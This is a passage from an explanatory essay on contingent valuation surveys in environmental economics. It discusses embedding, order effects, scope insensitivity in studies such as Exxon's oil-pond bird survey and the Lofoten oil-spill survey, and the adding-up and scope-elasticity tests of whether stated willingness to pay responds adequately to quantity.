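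Carson and colleagues object that households have committed much of their income in advance, to rent or car payments, and that people may also keep a separate mental account for good causes. If only $5,000 is free to spend, paying $1,000 uses up a fifth of it, and $85 becomes $68. To get down to 29 cents, the household would have to have spent 99.7 per cent of the money it considers available. Some people may well have a charity budget that tight, but the results of Baron and Greene's 11 experiments on embedding and related effects were generally inconsistent with the idea that people have fixed budgets for certain kinds of goods.

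Carson and colleagues argue that critics have a poor sense of how large substitution effects can be because their intuitions come from shopping. In a study of British consumers that they cite, people buy 8 per cent more food when the price of clothing doubles, and 21 per cent more clothing when the price of food doubles. These responses make the two look like weak substitutes. But the government fixes the quantity of a public good, so people can't choose how much to buy at a given price, and only the value they put on it can change. Calculating that change requires inverting the whole table of price responses, which turns small numbers into large ones. After the inversion, 1 per cent more clothing lowers the value of additional food by 2.55 per cent, and 1 per cent more food lowers the value of additional clothing by 7.19 per cent.

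Carson and colleagues also report falls in value of 255 and 719 per cent after a full unit of the other good is added. That can't be literally right, since a good that people want cannot lose more than all of its value. The figures describe small changes. But if the steeper rate also held for large changes, doubling the supply of food would remove more than 99 per cent of the value of extra clothing. A consistent person could therefore, in principle, show a fall as steep as the one in Kemp and Maxwell's survey.

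For substitution to explain the fall from $85 to $0.29, the other programmes would have to multiply the existing supply of substitutes by 2.2 at the steeper rate, or by nine at the gentler one. Even at the steeper rate, the respondent would have to believe that a list of public programmes more than doubles the world's supply of substitutes for an unpolluted Alaskan coast. The rates also come from food and clothing, which are no guide to how people value coastal wildlife.

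Another check needs no assumption about rates. A package that includes the Alaskan programme should be worth at least as much as that programme alone, so people who would pay $85 for Alaska should pay at least $85 for the package. Suppose they would pay exactly $85, because any one good programme satisfies them completely. An even split would then give each programme 29 cents only if the package contained about 293 programmes. With a dozen programmes, each would get about $7, so a person who gives Alaska 29 cents must consider it about 4 per cent as deserving as the average programme. It is odd that she would have valued the same programme at $85 if the interviewer had not mentioned the others.

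Economists have one good reply to this. The theory of WTP doesn't specify how a person should divide a total. The household with two lakes could split its $40 evenly or assign $30 to one lake and $10 to the other. So the 29 cents and the $14 in Vancouver may each be only a share of a total, not a WTP. To measure the value of a good that comes last in a sequence, an interviewer would have to ask people to suppose that they already had all the other goods and had paid for them, and then ask how much more they would pay. Carson and colleagues doubt that respondents take such pretending seriously.

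Substitution and limited income explain why a good loses value after a household has received and paid for other goods, but nobody in these surveys had received anything. Oil tanker traffic and household finances were the same for respondents who began with the broad programme as for those who heard only about Alaska. If a respondent had weighed Alaska against her other concerns before naming $85, she should have learned nothing new from a list of those concerns. It is much more likely that she hadn't thought of them until the list prompted her to, as one would expect with an unfamiliar good.

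Carson and colleagues quote the economist Daniel McFadden, who analysed surveys on wilderness areas for Exxon, as saying that the results showed either "extraordinarily strong diminishing returns" to preserving more wilderness or an effect of context that consistent preferences cannot produce. Either explanation may be plausible for the wilderness data. Substitution probably explains some of a fall by a factor of 293, but most of it looks like an effect of what people had in mind.

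### Smith and Harrison against the Vancouver study

Kahneman and Knetsch's article appeared with a commentary by the environmental economist V. Kerry Smith. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) count Smith both among those who attribute such anomalies to poor technique and among those who explain them by substitution and limited income.

The complaint about technique has some merit. Carson and colleagues also make it, saying that the calls were short and vague about the goods, how they would be provided and the obligation to pay. An interviewer who offers to "improve" rescue services has not said how many more ambulances there will be or how many lives they might save. A respondent who hears "disaster preparedness" may picture the same helicopters as one who hears "rescue equipment". If so, they can reasonably offer the same sum, and perfect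 embedding shows only that the interviewer described one good in two ways.

Vagueness is a weaker explanation for the fall from $123 to $14, because both groups were then valuing rescue equipment. People who had just thought about parks, wildlife and industrial waste may have pictured a smaller improvement in rescue services than people who had thought about nothing else. But accepting this explanation means accepting most of Kahneman and Knetsch's claim, since the good being valued would then change with the list. Smith's two explanations are also hard to reconcile, because if the questions were too vague to measure WTP, the answers cannot be evidence of ordinary substitution either.

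Kahneman and his co-authors answer that better wording would not remove the anomalies, because people use dollars to express an attitude rather than an economic preference. A careful survey could in principle settle this by describing the goods in full and varying only their order. *Two valuation questions in one survey* comes fairly close. It used four versions of a questionnaire, each asking about a comprehensive good and one of two parts of it, in one order or the other. There was some evidence that order mattered for one of the parts. Order effects can therefore survive in a proper survey, though this one found nothing like the 29-cent result.

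Kahneman and Knetsch had proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction rather than rescue equipment. Harrison (1992) objected in *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method* that economists do not care what a person's satisfaction consists of. "I call my utility 'jolly'," he wrote, and what others call theirs is their own business. On this view, the sum someone would really give up is her willingness to pay, whatever her reason.

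This is a correct account of how economists use the word "utility", but it doesn't explain the bottom row of the table. However good a household feels about rescue equipment, an official still has to decide whether to enter $123 or $14. Kahneman and Knetsch argued that if a good's place in the survey has such a large effect, whoever writes the survey can choose the result, and the values are arbitrary.

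Carson and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because they think all economic values depend on context. A rise in the price of chicken harms shoppers much more if beef, pork and fish become more expensive at the same time, and nobody concludes that the value of chicken is arbitrary. They also cite Nicholas Flores's proof that valuing public goods in sequence is formally equivalent to a familiar problem in politics, where the person who sets the order of votes can influence what passes. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the official would still like to know who decides the order in which the goods are valued.

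### Which order should count

For two lakes, the decision being made determines the order in which to value them. If the town is considering one lake and has no plans for the other, the right value is $30. If it has already cleaned the other lake, or has firmly committed to doing so, the right value is $10. If it will decide on both together, it should ask about them together and use $40. For damages, the order depends on which lakes are still clean. A polluter who spoils one of two clean lakes owes less than one who spoils the last, which is why the federal panel on CV wanted interviewers to remind people of similar resources that were still intact.

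Mistakes about the order can be costly even when every survey is accurate. Suppose cleaning each of two lakes costs $22 per household, and two departments each commission a study of their own lake. Both find a WTP of $30 and go ahead. Households pay $44 for a pair of lakes that is worth $40 to them, which leaves them $4 worse off than if neither lake had been cleaned. Cleaning only one would have left them $8 better off. Governments are prone to this error because, as Carson and colleagues point out, policymakers nearly always ask analysts whether a particular proposal would be an improvement, not which set of proposals would be best, so each proposal is valued as if it came first.

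To avoid the error, a department can ask about the projects jointly or in the order it expects to carry them out. It can also check whether valuing a project later in the order would reverse its decision. If cleaning the lake costs $5, the project is worth doing whether it is valued at $30 or $10, so the order doesn't affect the decision.

All this advice assumes that values change because of what people already have. When they change because of what the interviewer has mentioned, no fact about the world determines which order is correct. The Alaskan programme was a single proposal, which is a reason to use the $85 figure, but only if respondents would still have offered $85 with their other concerns in mind. The answers from Kemp and Maxwell's second group give good reason to doubt that they would. The $0.29 figure cannot safely be treated as the considered answer either, because a longer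 list or different headings would presumably have produced another figure.

Valuing the broadest package and letting experts divide the money can avoid the embedding problem only if the total depends on what is in the package. But in Vancouver, people offered slightly less for all environmental services than others offered for disaster preparedness alone.

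## Scope insensitivity: whether stated value rises with quantity

The Vancouver survey compared goods of different kinds, which left room to argue about what respondents thought each one included. A scope test avoids most of that argument by changing only the amount. Researchers describe a smaller and a larger quantity of the same good and check whether

WTP(larger quantity) > WTP(smaller quantity)

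as it should be for anyone who would like more of the good. In an internal scope test, each respondent values both quantities. In an external scope test, one random group values the smaller quantity and another group values the larger, and neither group knows about the other's question. Surveys pass internal tests almost every time. External tests are much harder to pass, and most of the dispute is about them.

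### Why separate groups make a harder test

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose one person would pay $10 to save a small number of birds and $12 to save a large number, while another would pay $200 and $240. Both would pay a fifth more for the larger number, and an internal test, in which each person values both numbers, would show this. In an external test, each person values only one. If the first person values the large number and the second values the small one, the survey records $12 for many birds and $200 for a few. Such differences between people even out in large random groups, but slowly, because a few respondents name very large sums. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that external tests therefore need much larger samples than internal ones for the same precision, and that the problem gets worse when many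 respondents place no value on any quantity.

People in an external test also have nothing to compare the quantity with. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle observes that this makes their task harder than a shopper's, since shoppers can see the alternatives side by side. The difficulty is probably greatest for unfamiliar goods, because few people can judge whether 20,000 is a large number of duck deaths in the way that a shopper can judge whether a punnet of strawberries is large.

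Kahneman thought that internal tests were too easy, and that economists had missed scope insensitivity because they relied on them. A respondent who has just priced the small quantity can see that the larger one should cost more, and can add something without considering how much larger it is. Carson's reply is a survey in which respondents valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but put almost no value on the third, which would have toppled many of the mineral towers for which the lake is famous. Clearly, they were not just adding money each time the quantity increased. But they could compare each level with the lower ones, and the survey cannot show whether separate groups, each given one level, would have produced the same pattern.

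### The lakes of Ontario

Kahneman first made the case for scope insensitivity in 1984, at a workshop of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In a short telephone survey, people in Toronto had said how much extra tax they would pay to maintain fish stocks, some for all the lakes in Ontario and others for the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman reported that people would pay only slightly more for the whole province than for Muskoka, and concluded that they were expressing an ideology rather than an economic value.

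The example spread through textbooks, but neither the original account nor the 1992 article with Knetsch that repeated it included a statistical test. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that WTP for all of Ontario was about 50 per cent higher. That is more than "slightly higher", and a larger survey might well have found it significant. It is also a small increase for so many more lakes, but Muskoka is a popular holiday district for people from Toronto, so its lakes may account for much of what they cared about. The result is too weak to support the conclusions that both sides have drawn from it.

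### Birds in oil ponds

Desvousges and colleagues, Exxon's research team, ran the experiment that made scope tests compulsory in damage assessment. One of them had read in a newspaper that more birds died in waste-oil ponds in the central United States than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The ponds were a simple case and less emotional than a tanker accident.

In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers recruited at two malls near Atlanta, Georgia, completed a 10- to 12-minute questionnaire on migratory waterfowl. The team chose Georgia because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the migration route that crosses the ponds, so that few respondents would ever have hunted or watched the birds. Respondents read that birds landed in the ponds and died, and that a proposed federal rule would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, the cost of which oil companies would pass on in higher prices. They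 then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

The versions differed only in whether the netting would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. After the team removed protest zeros, outliers and other answers it considered unusable, 855 remained.

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean WTP | $80 | $78 | $88 |
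| Median WTP | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |
| Mean from linear model | $59 | $59 | $71 |
| Mean from logarithmic model | $81 | $80 | $123 |

The team compared each pair of versions using two tests that do not assume a particular distribution of answers. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the number of birds had no effect, ran from 0.145 to 0.457, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models in the last two rows adjust for respondents' characteristics, such as age and whether they hunted waterfowl. The linear model showed no significant differences. In the logarithmic model, the stated value was much higher for 200,000 birds than for the other numbers, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the team preferred the linear model because it fitted better.

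The wide spread of answers limits what these tests can establish. The gap between the means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds has a margin of error of about $29 either way, so the true difference could be anything from a fall of $21 to a rise of $37. The experiment rules out that people would pay twice as much for a hundred times as many birds, but not that they would pay almost 50% more. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that the same differences in the linear model would have been significant with 700 to 1,000 people in each group.

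A companion experiment in the same malls asked people to value response centres that would prevent most of the damage from small oil spills, or from both small and large spills. People offered an average of $144 for protection against small spills and $95 for protection against all spills, with a median of $50 for both. When other respondents voted yes or no to a stated price, the two programmes did equally well. Carson objects that the questionnaire described the centres as preventing 90 per cent of the damage from small spills but only 75 per cent from large ones, which may have made the bigger programme look less effective. Even if it did, the bigger programme included all of the smaller one, so a respondent who read carefully had no reason to offer less for it.

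Boyle's statement that Exxon did not influence the choice of studies is not quite complete. William Desvousges recalls in his preface that Exxon sent its economists a list of ideas it wanted to investigate, that the team responded to several of them, and that company staff commented on every aspect of the research. He adds that he expected the bird survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised when it failed. The funding is a good reason to examine the design closely but a weaker reason to doubt the answers, because the team published its questionnaires and detailed results, and its opponents have reanalysed them.

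The federal panel on CV took the result seriously and wrote in its 1993 report that it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Economists who wanted to use CV in court now had to run external scope tests.

### What "about 2 per cent" can explain

The main objection to the bird survey is that it gave the deaths as percentages as well as absolute numbers. Respondents read that the deaths were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway. Someone who thought in percentages could reasonably have offered about the same amount in each case, because all three are small shares of a large population.

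This objection works well for the two lower numbers, whose labels differ by the word "much", but less well for the highest, because 2 per cent is at least twice any share below 1 per cent and the median was still $25. The valuation question itself also repeated only the absolute number. The objection implies that people care about the share of the population that dies and not about the number of dead birds. That would be sensible for somebody worried about the survival of the species, but a loss of 0.02 per cent doesn't threaten a species, and it is hard to see why such a person would pay $80 a year to prevent it.

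Leaving out the percentages might have made answers more sensitive to scope. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a meta-analysis by Ojea and Loureiro suggesting that stated values respond more to scope when surveys describe the change in absolute numbers. But Desvousges and colleagues included the percentages because, in focus groups for an earlier study, people who heard only absolute numbers often worked out the percentages for themselves.

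The team's focus groups suggest another explanation, because many participants had estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team added a sentence to discourage this, but it may not have been enough in a 10-minute questionnaire. Wire netting costs the same however many birds it saves, so a shopper who guessed at a fair contribution to the netting would have named the same sum in every version. If so, the survey failed to measure values at all. That is a serious fault in this questionnaire, but it does not show that a better one would also fail.

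### The same data with another test

Some failures to find scope sensitivity disappear when analysts test the more specific prediction from theory, that stated values should rise with quantity. The usual tests check only whether the groups differ in any way, so they can miss a weaker pattern that the more specific test can detect.

The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne asked 87 people to think aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire. Mean WTP was $84 for 2,000 birds, $62 for 20,000 and $122 for 200,000, and the medians were $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference. Carson analysed the logarithms of the answers, which reduces the influence of very large sums, and found that WTP rose with the number of birds, significant at the 5 per cent level. Without the two people who offered $1,000 or more, the means also rise, from $54 to $62 to $88.

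Another Exxon-sponsored study, by the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues, asked about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. A test that ignored their sizes found no significant difference in WTP (p = 0.42). Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a line to the same answers and found that WTP rose with acreage (p = 0.01). In another comparison, people would pay an average of $29 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $79 for all 57.

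Carson also looked for scope sensitivity in the original bird data. Using a version without the highest and lowest 10 per cent of answers, he estimated that each further per cent of the bird population added $8.48 to WTP (p = 0.001). That estimate implies a WTP of about $48 for 2,000 birds and $65 for 200,000. But the trimmed averages still do not rise at every step, and Carson concedes that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity if one accepts evidence from a quick shopping-mall survey.

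These reanalyses came after the results were known, and an analyst who tries several models and drops awkward answers will sometimes find a pattern that isn't there. The ordered tests are still fairer than the tests they replaced, because the order of the quantities was known from the start. They suggest that the true response to quantity in Exxon's studies was small and positive, and that the samples were often too small to detect it.

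### DDT off Southern California

Supporters of CV wanted a test with a proper survey. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) ran the best-known one. Their paper, *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, describes it as the first study to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. Several of the team had worked on the Alaskan survey, and they prepared this one with similar care, using focus groups, pretests and four pilot surveys.

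Interviewers visited Californians at home in 1994 and described how DDT and other industrial chemicals in the seabed near Los Angeles were harming the reproduction of local animals. They explained that the animals would eventually recover naturally, but that a programme could speed this up. Respondents voted on the programme at a one-time state tax of $10, $25, $80, $140 or $215. In the larger version, which 1,857 people heard, two birds (the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon) and two fish (the white croaker and the kelp bass) would recover 45 years sooner. In the smaller version, which 953 people heard, only the fish were affected, and they would recover 10 years sooner. Nearly three quarters of the people approached for each version took part.

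Willingness to pay was clearly higher for the larger programme. Carson reports a p-value below 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The samples were two to six times as large as those in the bird survey, and the interviews made it harder for respondents to skim.

The result is hard to interpret because the larger version added eagles and falcons. Most Americans know the bald eagle as a national symbol, but few people have any feelings about the white croaker. Someone who ignored the number of species and years could still have voted for the eagles. The study therefore refutes the extreme claim that respondents will pay the same for any good cause, but it does not show that they respond to quantity. A test of that would have to offer more of the same fish. The funding also deserves the scrutiny that Exxon's did, since NOAA paid for the study while assessing damages for the contamination.

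Much of the other evidence for CV has the same limitation. Carson notes that average WTP ranges from $0.65 among Florida anglers for a larger permitted catch of one fish to $5,000 among arthritis sufferers for a treatment. He also cites Smith and Osborne's meta-analysis of surveys on visibility in national parks, which is more relevant because it concerns different amounts of one good. They found that values rose systematically with the size of the improvement. But clear air is a familiar good, and visitors can see how much of it they are getting. Across 83 studies, Carson and others found that survey values agreed well with values inferred from what people spend, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. This comparison is possible only for goods that people use, however.

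### Four oil spills in the Arctic

Lopes and Kipperberg analysed a Norwegian web survey from April 2013 that varied quantity much more cleanly. It concerned the Lofoten Islands, a famous stretch of Arctic coast. The 1,400 respondents read that a ship would spil oil there within ten years unless the government took new precautions. Each read about one size of spill, from a small one fouling 5 kilometres of shore to a very large one fouling 400, with matching numbers of dead birds and seals. They then voted on an annual tax of between 100 and 2,500 kroner.

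Mean WTP rose with each increase in spill size, from 1,086 kroner for the smallest to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869. The difference between the smallest and the largest was significant (p = 0.002). But when Lopes and Kipperberg averaged the p-values of all six possible comparisons, they got 0.14, so the survey failed their test across the four sizes. The test is demanding because the two middle groups had only 200 people each and neighbouring sizes were fairly close in value.

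These results depend on how the data are analysed. The results above leave out about a quarter of the respondents, mostly because the reasons they gave for their votes suggested that they had rejected or misunderstood the question. When they are included, the difference between the smallest and largest spills is less certain (p = 0.03). An estimator that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution gives 1,141, 1,138 and 1,124 kroner for the three smaller spills, in order of size, and 1,327 for the largest. By these estimates, people hardly distinguish between the spills, except for the largest.

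Although the survey presented every spill as certain, respondents on average gave the small one a 54 per cent chance of happening and the very large one only 27 per cent. Someone who doubts that a disaster will occur has less reason to pay to prevent it. When Lopes and Kipperberg estimated what people would pay if they considered all four spills equally likely, the values ran from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner, and the overall p-value fell to 0.09. Some apparent indifference to quantity may therefore be disbelief, and an external test can't distinguish the two unless researchers ask respondents how likely they think each outcome is.

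Familiarity with the area did not clearly make people more sensitive to the size of a spill, although those who had visited would pay more to prevent a spill of any size. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that many Norwegians see Lofoten as exceptional, so that once oil has reached it, the length of fouled shore matters little. If so, values that barely rise with the size of the spill would accurately reflect what people care about. This explanation is reasonable for a famous landscape but much less convincing for ducks in remote ponds.

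### How often values rise

Carson searched for external scope tests published since Kahneman's talk and found more than 30 studies in which willingness to pay rose significantly with scope, and only a handful of clear failures. In 19 of the studies that passed, passive use of the good probably mattered. These results refute the claim that contingent valuation surveys cannot pass scope tests.

The list is much less useful as a pass rate. A study was listed if it contained one significant difference at the 10 per cent level, even if other comparisons in it failed. The list includes the two Exxon studies that Carson reanalysed. It also includes a survey on Kentucky horse farms in which people valued saving all the farms less than saving 75 per cent of them, perhaps because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. In another case, a pilot survey on toxins in fish found no difference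 between a partial and a complete information programme, but the researcher found one after rewriting the questionnaire. Better wording may have helped people understand the question, but if researchers revise failed surveys and publish the versions that pass, the published record will make the method look better than it is.

Whitehead and colleagues' count is less selective because they chose their 51 articles for the data reported, regardless of their conclusions. Sixteen of the articles allowed 52 comparisons in which theory predicts which group should pay more. Nine comparisons concerned the scope of a policy, 17 concerned the size of a health risk, and the rest concerned other differences, such as whether payment was real or hypothetical. All used a single yes/no vote.

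The share of comparisons that came out as predicted at the 10 per cent significance level depended heavily on the method used to turn votes into money values. It was 37 per cent with a common estimator that fits a smooth curve to the votes and cuts off negative values, 60 per cent with the Turnbull estimator, and 73 per cent with a related method that joins the vote shares at each cost with straight lines. The Turnbull and straight-line methods smooth out any rise in votes in favour as the cost increases, and they account for little of the uncertainty among people who accept the highest cost, so their margins of error look smaller. Whitehead and colleagues warn that tests based only on these two methods may mislead.

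With the smooth curve, WTP rose significantly in four of the nine scope comparisons and two of the 17 on health risk, although 12 of those 17 came from a single study. The failures do not prove that respondents ignored quantity. Whitehead and colleagues reran all 33 failed comparisons, of every kind, on the assumption that both groups reacted equally to cost, and 15 became significant. In nine of those 15, however, the data contradicted the assumption. They caution against reading their results as a verdict on CV, and their sample of scope tests is too small for one. Still, these scope tests suggest that a single yes/no vote with a few hundred respondents has a roughly even chance of detecting a rise, far from the near-certainty that Carson's list implies.

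Surveys on preventing oil spills have a similar record. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, only three had included an external scope test before the Lofoten study, and only the large study of the 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico passed.

Carson blames most failures on small samples, vague descriptions, larger programmes that respondents find less believable, and surveys by telephone or in shopping malls. The results above support the first three explanations well, but the evidence on the last is mixed, since at least one telephone survey has passed. His list omits how the larger programme differs from the smaller one. Surveys are most likely to pass when the larger programme adds something that people recognise, such as eagles, or when the quantities are extremely far apart, as with 5 and 400 kilometres of shore. They are more likely to fail when only a number changes and respondents don't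 know what it means.

One remedy is to ask each person about more than one quantity. Giguere, Moore and Whitehead surveyed people about protecting public forests from an insect pest. Answers to a single yes/no question failed the scope test, but answers to a series of such questions, with different areas and costs, passed. The series makes the estimates more precise because it yields more data from each person. It also lets respondents judge whether an area is large or small by comparing it with the others, which external tests were designed to prevent.

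## Adequate sensitivity: the adding-up test and scope elasticity

With a big enough sample, a scope test can detect a rise in willingness to pay (WTP) that is far too small to be plausible. Suppose people would pay an average of $60 to protect 50 kilometres of coast from oil and $70 to protect 100 kilometres, and the standard deviation of the answers is $100. With 200 people in each group, the $10 difference could easily be due to chance. With 800 in each group, it is significant at the 5 per cent level. The larger sample shows that the second 50 kilometres raised WTP, but not whether $10 is a believable value for it.

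The federal panel on CV was aware of the distinction. In a 1994 addendum that Lopes and Kipperberg quote, it explained that it would reject surveys whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", a criterion that concerns the size of the response. Economists still had to decide how much response is enough, and they have mostly used two measures.

### Adding up the parts

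Peter Diamond proposed a test that requires no prior opinion about what the good is worth. Let q0 be the coast without protection, q1 the coast with its first half protected, and q2 the coast with both halves protected. Call the most a person would pay for the first half A. With v for well-being and y for income, as before,

v(y − A, q1) = v(y, q0)

Once she has the first half and has paid for it, call the most she would pay for the second half B:

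v(y − A − B, q2) = v(y − A, q1)

The right-hand side of the second line is the left-hand side of the first, so

v(y − A − B, q2) = v(y, q0)

But the sum that makes her exactly as well off with the whole coast protected as with none of it is, by definition, her WTP for the whole. It must therefore equal A + B. Written out in full, the condition is

WTP(q0→q2; y) = WTP(q0→q1; y) + WTP(q1→q2; y − WTP(q0→q1; y))

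The derivation assumes that she has a stable ranking of money and coast, and that more money always makes her better off. It doesn't restrict how quickly the value she places on additional protected coast declines. Substitution and limited income can make B much smaller than A, but the condition still holds because she values the second half after receiving and paying for the first. The household with two lakes passes the test, since $30 plus $10 is $40.

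Researchers can run the test with three random groups, whose averages should add up in the same way. Here are two imaginary surveys:

| | Survey that passes | Survey that fails |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the coast | $60 | $60 |
| Second half, with the first half provided and paid for | $10 | $55 |
| Whole coast | $70 | $70 |
| Sum of the two halves | $70 | $115 |

An ordinary scope test uses only the $60 and the $70, so it gives the same result for both surveys. People in the survey that passes the adding-up test want half the coast protected and care little about the rest, while people in the survey that fails it offer roughly the same sum for whatever piece of coast the interviewer mentions.

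Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on “Reply to ‘On the adequacy of scope test results’”*, quotes a practical example from Diamond. One survey had asked about a partial clean-up of the Upper Clark Fork River Basin in Montana, and another about a complete one. Diamond suggested a third survey that would tell people the government had already committed to the partial clean-up, at the stated cost to them, and ask how much more they would pay to complete it.

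Whitehead, an environmental economist who defends CV, thinks respondents would struggle to suppose so much. He also points out that laboratory researchers have found the adding-up condition hard to impose even for ordinary market goods. This suggests that the problem is not unique to surveys, but it also raises doubts about the equation for WTP, which is supposed to describe shoppers too.

### A bigger rescue or a bigger problem

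Some surveys may fail a consistency test even without a third group. Diamond (1993), in *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, starts from a simple model in which a person's well-being is her income plus U(b), the satisfaction she gets from the existence of b birds. Each further bird adds a little less satisfaction than the one before.

Suppose there are x birds, of which z are in danger, and a survey varies the number y that a programme would rescue. Then

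WTP = U(x − z + y) − U(x − z)

Each rescued bird joins a larger surviving population, so WTP rises less than in proportion to y. But a survey can instead vary the number in danger and offer to save them all:

WTP = U(x) − U(x − y)

A bigger disaster would leave fewer birds, and each further loss matters more, so willingness to pay to prevent the disaster should rise more than in proportion to its size. Diamond compares this with insurance, where a risk-averse person will pay more than twice as much for full cover against a loss twice as large.

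The survey on birds in oil ponds used the second design, so by this argument people should have offered more than 100 times as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. They offered $88 for the larger number and $80 for the smaller. If they would really pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, they should pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000, which few households could afford. The more natural conclusion is that the $80 was too high. Someone who would really pay $88 for 200,000 birds should pay no more than 88 cents for 2,000.

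Diamond's model assumes that each loss hurts more than the last, which may not be true of a place like Lofoten, where the first oil could do most of the harm. The adding-up test avoids this problem because it holds whether each further loss hurts more or less than the one before.

Diamond and colleagues had applied similar reasoning in their survey on three western wilderness areas. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, explain that the survey asked what people would pay to keep out commercial loggers, who would take 1 per cent of the timber a year. Some respondents valued saving a single area, while others were told that two were under threat and valued saving both. By the logic of the growing problem, saving both should be worth more than the sum of the values given for each area alone. Diamond says the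 answers did not come close to this.

Kahneman and colleagues report that in another wilderness survey, by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard (1993), residents of four western states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 areas in those states than to protect one. For a similar survey, Diamond calculated that 57 areas totalling 13 million acres should be worth more than ten times as much as a single area of 1.3 million acres.

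Exxon paid for this research, and Carson notes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that Diamond, McFadden, Desvousges and Kahneman also testified before the federal panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Diamond wrote the 1993 paper without outside funding, but disclosed that Exxon and other industry sources had supported some of his earlier work. He doubted that any survey would measure passive-use value satisfactorily, and complained that he knew of no supporter of CV who had run such a test on their own survey. A year later, Diamond and Hausman wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test.

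### Scope elasticity

The other yardstick needs only two groups. Scope elasticity is the percentage change in WTP for a 1 per cent change in quantity, and for two quantities Q1 and Q2 it is

scope elasticity = ln(WTP2 ÷ WTP1) ÷ ln(Q2 ÷ Q1)

An elasticity of 1 means WTP rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 means it does not rise at all. At 0.2, doubling the quantity raises WTP by 15 per cent. For the birds, WTP rose by a factor of 88/80 while the quantity rose by a factor of 100, so the elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100) = 0.095/4.605, or 0.02.

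Scope elasticity makes very different surveys comparable. Kahneman and colleagues cite a British study in which people would pay 29 per cent more for a programme that prevented three times as many non-fatal road injuries. They also cite an unpublished American study, described by Carson and Mitchell, in which WTP to reduce the risk from chlorinated drinking water was $3.78 when the risk was 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people and $15.23 when it was 2.43. The two elasticities are almost the same, because the fourfold rise in WTP in the American study was a response to a risk about 600 times as large.

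| Survey | Change in quantity | Change in WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 2,000 to 200,000 | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Western wilderness | 1 area to 57 | up 28% | 0.06 |
| Lofoten oil spills | 5 km to 400 km of shore | 1,086 to 1,869 kroner | 0.12 |
| Chlorinated water | about 600 times the risk | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |
| British road injuries | 3 times as many prevented | up 29% | 0.23 |

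The scope elasticity depends on how the analyst measures quantity. Carson's comparison of $29 for one wilderness area with $79 for all 57 gives an elasticity of 0.44 if people care about acres and 0.25 if they care about the number of areas.

Economists disagree about how high scope elasticity should be. Lopes and Kipperberg report that Amiran and Hagen (2010) argue that any value between 0 and 1 is consistent with standard preferences, and prove that some well-behaved preferences produce an arbitrarily small response. Burrows and colleagues (2017) suggest a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposes elasticity as a measure of economic significance and accepts any value significantly above zero as plausible.

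Whitehead's criterion, that the elasticity be significantly above zero, is too lenient to establish adequate sensitivity. The elasticity is positive whenever WTP rises at all, so the criterion is nearly the same as the original scope test, and a trivial rise can again pass if the sample is large. Reporting the elasticity is still useful because it shows readers how small the rise was.

A fixed minimum elasticity has the opposite fault, because it can reject consistent answers. Suppose the household with two polluted lakes also has a third, which it would pay $3 to clean after the other two. Its WTP is $30 for one lake, $40 for two and $43 for three, so its answers add up. Its elasticity is 0.42 between one lake and two but 0.18 between two and three, so a minimum of 0.2 would reject its answer about the third lake. Real values can flatten even faster. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of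 giant panda conservation in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. A researcher who compared 200 hectares with 400 would find hardly any response, through no fault of the survey.

For some goods, even an elasticity of 0.5 is far too low. Diamond's argument about growing problems implies an elasticity above 1. Willingness to pay to reduce small risks of death should have an elasticity close to 1, because a reduction twice as large gives a person twice the chance of being saved, and the payment is too small to change her finances much. If the water payments each cover one person for a year, dividing them by the risk removed gives about $945,000 per death prevented for the small risk and $6,300 for the large one. A regulator could justify or reject almost any treatment plant by choosing between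 those figures. Diminishing returns cannot explain the difference, because preventing the last death matters as much as preventing the first.

### Poultry litter in Oklahoma

William Desvousges, who worked on Exxon's bird survey, later reviewed the published scope tests with two other economists to see whether the responses were large enough (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012, *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*). They could not tell for the vast majority of studies. They judged the response inadequate in all three studies where they could tell, which included the Exxon wilderness study by Diamond and colleagues and a 1990 study by Samples and Hollyer.

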